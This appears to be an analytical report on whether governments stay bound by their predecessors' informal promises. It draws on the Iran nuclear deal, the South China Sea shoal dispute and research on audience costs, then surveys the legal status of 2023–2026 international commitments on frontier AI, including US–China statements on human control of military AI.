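In March 2024 a former spokesman for Marcos's predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, said that Duterte's government had made a "gentleman's agreement" with China to send only food and water to the ship, and no building materials. Duterte denied making such a deal but said that the two sides had kept to the status quo. Marcos said he was "horrified" by the idea of a secret compromise over Philippine territory. It was difficult for China to prove what Duterte had said and that it amounted to a commitment.

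China then pointed to an arrangement with a military commander. Its embassy in Manila said the two sides had agreed in early 2024 on a "new model" for supply missions, after talks with the Philippine military's Western Command. Philippine newspapers published what they described as a transcript of a January telephone call between a Chinese official and the head of that command, Vice Admiral Alberto Carlos. According to the transcript, the Philippines would send one coast guard vessel and one supply boat, and tell China in advance. Carlos told the Philippine Senate in May that he had spoken to a Chinese military attaché but had made no secret agreement.

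Carlos, a regional commander, held none of the three offices, and nobody produced full powers for him. The embassy said that the defence secretary and the national security adviser had approved the arrangement, but both denied it. The adviser also called for Chinese diplomats to be expelled over the alleged recording, and the military replaced Carlos.

Relations at the shoal worsened. On 17 June 2024, Chinese coast guards armed with knives and axes confronted a Philippine supply mission, and a Philippine sailor lost a thumb. On 21 July the two governments announced a provisional arrangement for supplying the ship, and a mission passed without a clash six days later. Although China had accused Marcos of breaking several promises, it made a new agreement with his government because both sides wanted to avoid another fight. They disagreed almost at once about what the arrangement required. China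 said that the Philippines had to give notice and allow inspections, but the Philippines denied this, and neither government published the text.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 was much more detailed than any of these. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked its compliance. In return, the United States and other powers agreed to lift sanctions. Nobody signed the plan, and in November 2015 the US State Department told Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and rested on political commitments. The Security Council had, however, endorsed it in Resolution 2231.

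Iran had some warning that the 2015 nuclear deal might not last. In March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement made without Congress "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump campaigned against the deal, and on 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving it. By then, IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump argued that the deal was too weak because some limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles.

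The other governments tried to preserve the Iran nuclear deal without the United States. The European Union forbade its companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions, and France, Germany and Britain set up a channel for trade with Iran. Most large companies left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the American market. The channel did not complete a transaction until 2020, and its owners closed it three years later.

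Iran kept to the nuclear deal's limits for another year. From May 2019 it abandoned them in stages, citing a paragraph of the deal that allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade. Iran also sued the United States at the ICJ, but under a 1955 friendship treaty rather than the nuclear deal.

In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran under Resolution 2231, which let a "participant" in the 2015 nuclear deal do so. It argued that the resolution still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members objected, mostly because the United States had left the deal two years earlier. When a government repudiates a deal, its partners may also refuse it the deal's benefits.

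President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, negotiating with Iran mostly through intermediaries. Because his predecessor had left the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would do the same. Biden's negotiators could not give one because the deal was a political commitment. The talks also ran into disputes about inspections and about the US listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization, so the missing guarantee does not fully explain why they failed.

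### Do voters punish a leader who breaks his word?

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support a leader loses at home by making a commitment and then breaking it. If a leader would lose a lot of support this way, foreign governments have a reason to believe what the leader tells them.

Audience costs, the domestic disapproval leaders face for breaking their word, are hard to observe in history because leaders who expect them will avoid breaking their word. Michael Tomz therefore ran an experiment on a national sample of just over 1,100 American adults, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). All participants read about a country that invaded its neighbour and a US president who ultimately did nothing. Some read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that he had first threatened to push out the invaders. Disapproval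 was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the threat. Since the invasion and the final American policy were the same in both versions, the threat accounts for the difference.

Threats of war differ from promises to cooperate, however, because a president who makes an empty threat looks weak, while one who leaves a trade or arms deal can claim to be standing up for his country. Jack Levy and colleagues' *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) also tested a case closer to a broken promise, in which a president says he will stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Participants penalised him too, which suggests that people dislike inconsistency as well as weakness.

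Stephen Chaudoin found in *Promises or Policies?* (2014) that breaking a trade agreement mattered most to Americans who had no firm opinion on trade. Those who already favoured or opposed trade barriers mostly judged the policy on its merits and cared much less about the broken agreement. This fits Trump and Moon, who both told voters that the earlier deal was bad and then acted accordingly. Their supporters had little reason to see this as a broken promise, and might have punished them for keeping the deal.

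Leaders can also explain themselves. In an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (*When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, 2012), Americans were more forgiving when a president said new information had changed his mind. Most experiments give participants a few sentences and ask for an immediate verdict, so they leave out the allies who repeat a real leader's explanation and the opponents who attack it.

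Historical studies have found that leaders are punished much less than the experiments suggest. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found that in real crises leaders seldom made threats so clear that they could not back down, and that the public cared more about the substance of the policy than about consistency. Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion about audience costs in a study of great-power crises. The 16 points that Tomz measured are therefore best read as the effect that breaking one's word can have when everyone knows about it, not as an estimate of how many votes a leader would lose by repudiating a real commitment.

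Almost all of this work also concerns leaders who break their own word. Sarah Croco's *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011) offers some evidence about successors. Among leaders whose countries lost wars, she found that domestic audiences tended to punish those responsible for entering the war, including successors with political ties to the leader who began it, and to spare those who had merely inherited it. Her evidence comes from wars rather than agreements, but a new president from another party who repudiates a predecessor's agreement could plausibly benefit from the same distinction.

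### Does a reputation belong to the leader or the country?

Foreign governments have less reason to forgive a new leader who repudiates a predecessor's promise, because they lose its benefit whoever made it. But they also have to decide how to treat that leader's own successor, and a theory by Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith suggests that they should start afresh.

McGillivray and Smith model relations between two countries as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do well if they cooperate but each can gain in the short run by cheating. If a leader cheats, the other country refuses to cooperate with him while he is in office, but is willing to cooperate again under his successor. They set out the idea in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-Specific Punishments* (2000) and developed it in their book *Punishing the Prince* (2008).

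Suppose a country's citizens get three points a year when other countries cooperate with it, and one point when they don't. If a leader cheats and cooperation ends, the citizens lose two points for every year he stays. If they would lose three points in the political upheaval of removing him, it is worth doing if he would otherwise stay for two more years. If removing him would mean a revolution that sets them back 20 points, they will probably put up with him. Elected leaders are easier to remove, so they have more to fear from cheating, and foreign governments have more reason to trust them.

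In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, McGillivray and Smith (2004) tested a related prediction using trade between pairs of countries. They found that changes of leader disrupted trade much more in autocracies than in democracies. That is consistent with the theory, though a change of ruler in an autocracy often brings upheaval that would disrupt trade anyway.

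The theory assumes that citizens want the cooperation back. It works less well if they elected the leader to end the agreement, or if they blame the other country for the breakdown. Iran's behaviour also does not fit neatly with the theory, which predicts that Iran would refuse to deal with Trump and start afresh with Biden. Iran instead demanded guarantees from Biden, and it opened talks with Trump in April 2025, after he returned to office. Iran was weaker by then and Trump was threatening to bomb it, so its willingness to talk may have had little to do with trust.

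*Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth, 2018) uses two survey experiments to test whether reputations belong to leaders or countries. One was about unnamed countries and the other about a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. Participants used past behaviour to judge how firmly a country would stand in a dispute. The country's record had a large effect on their judgements, and the leader's record had a moderate one. The leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision.

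This suggests that a new leader inherits much of his country's reputation, but can change it more easily if he personally controls foreign policy. However, the experiments measured a reputation for resolve, not for keeping agreements. A country can be known both for standing firm in a crisis and for dropping deals after elections. In addition, the participants were ordinary people, while diplomats know far more about a particular government and have their own reasons to forgive it.

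General opinion of a country can change much faster. In 12 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed in both 2020 and 2021, the median share of people with confidence in the US president rose from 17% for Trump to 75% for Biden. But people can like a new president and still doubt that his country will keep its promises after he leaves, which was Iran's concern.

### What partners do after a state leaves

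Studies of real withdrawals avoid some of the problems with surveys. Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2025) examines how withdrawing from treaties affects later cooperation, and argues that it mainly harms a state's relations with the remaining members rather than its reputation everywhere. This makes sense because the remaining members lose from the withdrawal, while other countries may not care or may even agree with it.

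Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied more than a century of departures from international organisations in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025). They found that states often leave, or threaten to leave, to bargain for changes in the organisation. This sometimes works, but it can also damage the departing state's reputation and its cooperation with others. Leaders may therefore repudiate a commitment even when they know it will harm their state in some way, because they expect a better deal.

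Neither study can completely separate the effect of leaving an agreement from the reasons for leaving. States tend to withdraw from agreements with countries they already get on badly with, so cooperation might have declined anyway. Lawful withdrawal also differs from denying that a promise was ever made. A state that gives twelve months' notice under an exit clause has followed the agreed terms for leaving, and its partners may well judge it less harshly than a state whose leader suddenly disowns a foreign minister's promise.

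In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied military alliances from 1919 to 1989. They found that non-democratic states were more likely to break an alliance early when a new leader relied on different social groups for support than the previous leader had. Such changes had no clear effect in democracies. Alliances are unusually formal promises, often with parliamentary approval, so the finding about democracies is weak reassurance about an unsigned deal like the one with Iran.

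### What a new leader inherits

A leader who drops a predecessor's promise probably loses little support at home, especially if he campaigned against it. The experiments that find a substantial loss of support mostly involve leaders who contradict themselves. Croco's results and the experience of Trump and Moon support the same conclusion, although no single issue decides an election.

A leader who repudiates a predecessor's commitment has less protection abroad than at home. Japan held South Korea to the settlement, and Iran held the United States to the nuclear deal, rather than treating the agreements as personal promises by Park and Barack Obama. How each government responded depended heavily on what it could do. Iran could expand its nuclear programme, and China could block supply boats. Japan had already paid, so it could only protest and refuse to renegotiate.

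The successor to a leader who repudiated a promise seems to inherit a narrower distrust. The evidence does not show that one broken promise makes a country untrustworthy on every subject, and governments that need an agreement will deal even with a leader they have accused of bad faith, as China did with Marcos. The distrust is strongest when the successor wants to revive the same promise with the same partner. Lee could ease it by accepting a settlement he disliked, but Biden could not ease it because Iran wanted an assurance about presidents who had not yet been elected.

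These four disputes are not a representative sample. They became well known because a government complained loudly and for years, while researchers rarely study promises that a new leader dropped without a reaction from the other side. The average harm from repudiation may therefore be lower than these cases suggest. It could also be higher, because a government that expects the next leader to repudiate a deal may never offer one, and nobody can count the deals that governments did not offer.

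## What have governments promised each other about frontier AI, and is any of it binding?

Governments have made each other many promises about AI since 2023, but very few are legally binding. Two of the main texts are treaties, and neither deals mainly with frontier AI. The promises that most directly address its dangers, such as setting risk limits for new models or keeping humans in charge of military decisions, appear only in political declarations, official summaries of meetings and remarks to journalists.

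| Commitment | Who accepted it | What they promised | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states, including the US and China, and the EU | To identify the risks of frontier AI together | Political |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement, May 2024 | Ten states and the EU (declaration); 27 states and the EU (statement) | To cooperate on AI safety and work on shared risk thresholds | Political |
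| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | Signatories include the US, the UK and the EU | To keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty; binds those that ratify it, once it is in force |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | US and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Almost certainly political |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 states, several organisations and a company | Dialogue on AI governance, jobs and energy | Political |
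| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 states and organisations | Wider access to AI, mostly through voluntary schemes | Political |
| Agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 states | To set up an organisation in Shanghai | Very probably a treaty; unclear whether signature was enough |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | To hold talks and open a channel for AI incidents | Unclear, probably political |
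| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and ten companies | Testing, warnings and disclosure | Political |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten states | Safer supply chains for AI, and working groups | Probably political |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US and China, by the American account | Human involvement in military decisions | Unclear, probably political |
| UN committee resolution on AI, November 2026 | 79 states in favour, 57 against | Support for UN talks on civilian AI | Recommendation |

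### Four summits

The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the summit's declaration, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to study the risks together. They promised much less about policy, leaving each country to develop its own and acknowledging that these policies might differ. A new leader could change a country's AI policy completely without contradicting the declaration.

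The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more definite plan. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, said they would work on thresholds, the levels of risk at which a frontier model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. According to TVC News, governments and AI companies agreed to define them at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The Paris summit did not define them. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, governments recognised "the need for a global reflection" on safety and many other subjects. Anthropic, an American AI company, called the summit a "missed opportunity". No government could claim that another had broken the law, because the Seoul ministers had announced a plan without accepting a duty to reach agreement.

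The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's text. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation". Britain objected partly because it found the text too weak, and a spokesperson for the prime minister said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Refusing had no more legal effect than signing would have had, but it meant that neither government made a commitment in Paris that it could later repudiate.

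The list of signatories in the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* is good evidence that the Paris statement is not a treaty. It includes the company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and a European consumer organisation alongside the governments. These three organisations cannot conclude treaties, and governments that meant to create legal duties for one another would hardly have included them as signatories.

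The United States, China and Britain all joined the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The text dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and left safety largely to voluntary measures by industry. This may explain why governments that disagreed in Paris could all accept it.

None of the four summit texts has clauses on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal, which treaties usually have. Some governments still kept their promises. Britain, the United States, Japan and others set up public institutes to test advanced models, and the Bletchley summit led to a regular scientific report on AI safety by an international group of experts. All of this depends on the policy of whichever governments are in power, and they don't need a legal reason to stop.

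### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States and Israel signed on the first day. The convention is plainly a treaty, since its parties "shall" take measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI systems, and it has the usual clauses on ratification and withdrawal.

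The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and then only for the states that have ratified. No state ratified it in the first year after signing.

The United States signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it, so it has, at most, a signatory's limited duty not to defeat the convention's purpose. The Trump administration has opposed international control of AI in general terms. At the UN in February 2026, American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She was talking about a UN panel, so her words are not a clear notice that the United States will never join the convention, but they make it very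 unlikely that this administration will ask the Senate to approve it.

Even full ratification of the convention would place few limits on frontier AI. The convention applies mainly to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, which build nearly all frontier models, each party can either apply the convention's duties or take other suitable measures. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. A government that ratified would have to maintain a system for assessing AI's risks to human rights, but it would still have wide discretion over how a laboratory trains or releases a powerful model.

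### An organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which is very probably correct because states normally need a treaty to create an intergovernmental organisation with its own members and headquarters.

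It is less clear which states the agreement already binds. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (EIN Presswire, 2026), the official account, describes the signatories as becoming founding members. But an agreement of this kind usually takes effect for a state only after that state ratifies it. In June 2015, for example, 50 countries signed the articles of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The articles entered into force that December, after enough countries had ratified them, and a country that had only signed was not yet a member. If the Shanghai agreement works the same way, a new government in a signatory state could still decline to join.

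The rank of the signatories could also matter. Foreign ministers signed for China, Pakistan and Laos, so their authority to sign is not in doubt. Indonesia's signatory was Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, Kazakhstan's was Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister for AI, and Russia's was Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the president's office. These three needed full powers unless the other states had agreed to waive the requirement. They probably had them, since the hosts of a formal signing ceremony usually check. A later government that denied its signatory's authority would have to show that he lacked full powers, and ratification would cure the defect anyway.

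The organisation's stated aim is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". This aim does not oblige members to restrict any particular model. Members of an international organisation typically have to pay contributions and respect the legal status of its staff. This organisation will be able to adopt decisions that bind its members only if they gave it that power in the agreement.

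### Signing beside companies, and beside allies

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting led to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six states signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

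This text deals with frontier models more directly than the Council of Europe convention does. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models and to develop common technical standards. They did not agree on shared risk limits, which governments had discussed since Seoul. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

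A company's signature cannot turn a text into a treaty. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession between Iran and a British-owned company was only a contract, even though Britain had been closely involved in the dispute that led to it. The six states could still have made binding promises to one another in the same document, but the mixed list of signatories and the lack of any known means of enforcement suggest that they did not.

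US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Bessent's presence does not commit his government to anything, because a state does not accept a meeting's result by attending.

Six days later, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Anews, the signatories called for less dependence on single suppliers and agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The declaration is about protecting the chips, energy and transport that AI needs, and hardly addresses how the models themselves behave.

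Pax Silica is a US-led group on technology supply chains. In its first declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the members "affirm our shared commitment" to prosperity and economic security. In June 2026, 35 countries signed another text about the opportunities of AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics have faulted the initiative for being non-binding, among other things.

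The San Francisco text probably isn't binding either. Its promise to create working groups is specific enough to check, but governments often make such promises in political texts. Clauses on entry into force, or a signatory's decision to register the declaration with the UN, would be evidence that it is binding.

### Votes at the United Nations

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The following February, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. WTOP News quotes Lovelace, the American diplomat, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". No state has to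 follow the panel's findings.

Russia then drafted a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue, which Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it on 24 November 2026. Brazil, India and China were among the 79 states in favour, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The text has 13 points and covers only civilian AI. In one, quoted in Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, states say that human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system.

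EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports several reasons for the 57 votes against the draft. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. These explanations make it hard to treat a vote against the draft as a vote against human rights or AI safety.

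Reports differ on the number of abstentions, though the result is the same either way. Russian accounts, including Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give 42, while EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gives 47. Turnout slightly favours 47, which would mean that 183 states took part, the same number as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms. With 42 abstentions, the total would be 178. However, EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution, so one of its two figures may be a copying error.

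The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December 2026. Even if the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will be a recommendation to states, though the Assembly can assign UN staff and money to the panel and the dialogue.

### Washington and Beijing, 2024 to September 2026

The most important promises are between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The White House said that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed this statement.

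This is the best documented of the two countries' AI promises, because both governments published it and it concerns a decision that each controls. Both presidents were heads of state, so nobody could question their authority. But "affirmed the need" describes a shared view. The presidents did not say what each state would do, how the other could check or how long the arrangement would last, so the statement almost certainly created no legal obligation.

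About a year later, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, France and Britain voted against the resolution, but China did not.

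That vote is weak evidence of a retreat from the Lima statement. The resolution covered nuclear command systems more broadly than the Lima statement did. France, Britain and the United States had jointly declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government can keep that policy and still object to the Assembly making demands about its nuclear command systems.

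In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, The Straits Times reported in *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Bessent had said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first dialogue took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

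Before that summit, however, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was also China's position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi, by contrast, spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The US and Chinese governments announced the results separately on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which nearly match. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026".

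The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the two sides had agreed to use it. China kept writing "AI". Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, which is polite but not agreement. The difference should not affect the channel, since both governments plainly meant the same technology. But it shows that an American announcement of what China has agreed to may need checking against the Chinese text.

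The channel is the hardest of these promises to classify. Both governments confirmed it, and opening a communication line is a concrete act, but they published only summaries of a summit, not a signed agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, so a court would have trouble deciding when either state had broken the promise.

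Some have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline, which had a firmer legal basis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva in June 1963 that took effect on signature, with an annex on the cable route and the equipment at each end. The two governments may yet sign a similar document for the AI channel, and if they do, its wording will matter more than the September announcements.

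Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At about the same time, he announced a voluntary AI accord, but it is with six American technology companies, so it is not a promise to any state.

Trump's remarks did not end the contacts. On 11 November, Bessent told a dinner in New York that the United States would discuss the technology with China in Shenzhen. He hoped the two countries could exchange standards for testing models and build a channel for reporting risks, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). His hope of building such a channel suggests that the one from September was not yet fully working.

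### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese summary also recorded a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, and that the American government had not yet published its own summary.

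Bessent was more specific the next day. He told the American business channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the promise in different ways during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The broadest version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the narrowest might cover only the decision to start an offensive and would allow AI to run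 much of it afterwards.

The two governments' wording also differs. China's phrase, "under human control," is a general principle for all AI, and Xi had used almost the same phrase in Washington in September. Bessent's word, "involved," sets a narrower and possibly weaker standard, because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is arguably involved but hardly in control. The Chinese account does not contradict Bessent, but it does not confirm a military promise either.

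### Could the Shenzhen understanding bind anyone?

Oral agreements can bind states, and both presidents had the authority to make one, so the commitment could be binding even without a written text. But it would be hard to prove what they said. When Denmark relied on Norway's spoken promise about Greenland, both foreign ministries had notes of the conversation that largely agreed. The American and Chinese governments presumably have notes from Shenzhen too, but neither has published them.

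Bessent's interview does not supply a binding promise. He does not hold one of the three offices and, more importantly, he was describing a past conversation to an American television audience, not making a promise to China. His words are evidence that an agreement existed, but he had a political interest in presenting the trip as a success.

China's silence about the interview does not prove much either, especially since China had shown in September that it prefers not to contradict Trump's team openly. If the United States sent China an official note setting out the promise, silence in reply would be stronger evidence.

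The understanding's vague terms would also make it hard to treat as binding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. On the public evidence, the understanding is best treated as a political commitment, though an unpublished record with clearer terms could change that.

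Both countries have relevant duties whatever the presidents agreed. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and a state that uses AI must still follow them. But those laws do not expressly require a human to approve every major operation. 72news.ru reports that UN discussions on regulating AI weapons were put off until 2028, so a wider treaty on the subject is unlikely for now.

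At a White House briefing on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. VOA reports that Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he objects only to rules made by international bodies and accepts ones he negotiates himself with Xi. But Trump described only a plan to agree on guardrails, and his words do not clearly commit the United States even to negotiate.

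## What would a repudiation do to a frontier AI commitment?

Most promises governments have made each other about frontier AI are political, so a leader could drop them without breaking the law. Cases are harder when the status of a promise is unclear, or when another government acts on it before the leader changes his mind. The Shenzhen understanding is a real promise of unclear status. The two cases after it are invented, one about a vote in an international AI body and the other about a promise by a technical official.

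### Suppose a president denied the Shenzhen understanding

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Suppose that in the spring Trump posts that he never agreed to this, or that China's foreign ministry denies it on Xi's behalf.

Neither government could plead a lack of authority, because both presidents can bind their states. Bessent's own authority is less certain, but this matters little because he was only reporting the presidents' promise. He is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and he had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the AI dialogue. He could perhaps promise that the United States will attend the next round of talks, but rules for launching military operations are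 outside a treasury secretary's usual field.

China could treat the understanding as a unilateral declaration by the United States only if someone with the authority to commit the United States had stated it clearly in public. Trump was vaguer than Bessent. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, as reported in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Bessent spoke of military decisions and Trump of undefined guardrails, so their statements, unlike the French statements on nuclear tests, do not form a single commitment.

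If Xi issued the denial, the American statements would be even less useful. Under principle 9 of the International Law Commission's guiding principles, one state's declaration cannot create obligations for another state unless the other state clearly accepts them. Any commitment binding China would therefore have to come from China's own statements, and Xi's call to keep AI under human control, which Global Times relayed, was a proposal for joint work, not a promise about what Chinese forces will do.

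An oral agreement fits Bessent's description better, because he told CNBC that "both sides agree". Article 3 of the Vienna Convention allows for such an agreement, but the government relying on it has to prove what each president said and that both meant to commit their states, not just to share an opinion. The interpreters' and note-takers' records would be the most useful evidence. They might show whether Xi answered Trump or only listened, which operations the two had in mind, and when the arrangement was to start. Orders to either country's armed forces that cited the Shenzhen talks would also help, since governments do not usually rewrite military procedures just because their leaders exchanged views.

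None of this evidence is public. The two governments do put other military arrangements in writing when they want to. In September they had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to a Chinese foreign ministry summary quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The presidents could easily have used a formal agreement, so it is less likely that they meant to bind their states without one, as with Mali's president and his remark about Bamako.

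The effect of a denial would depend partly on which president issued it. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ gave particular weight to statements in which senior officials acknowledge facts unfavourable to their own state. China could therefore quote Bessent against Trump, although Bessent had presented the agreement as an achievement, not an admission. The same interview would be of little use to the United States against Xi, because a government's account of what its rival conceded is easy to dismiss as self-serving.

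On the public evidence, either president could deny the understanding without breaching a legal obligation. If both governments' notes recorded a clear exchange of promises, the denial would fail, and the state would need a lawful way to withdraw. By analogy with written treaties that have no exit clause, it would have to show that the arrangement allowed withdrawal and then give about a year's notice. No court could rule without both countries' consent, since neither accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

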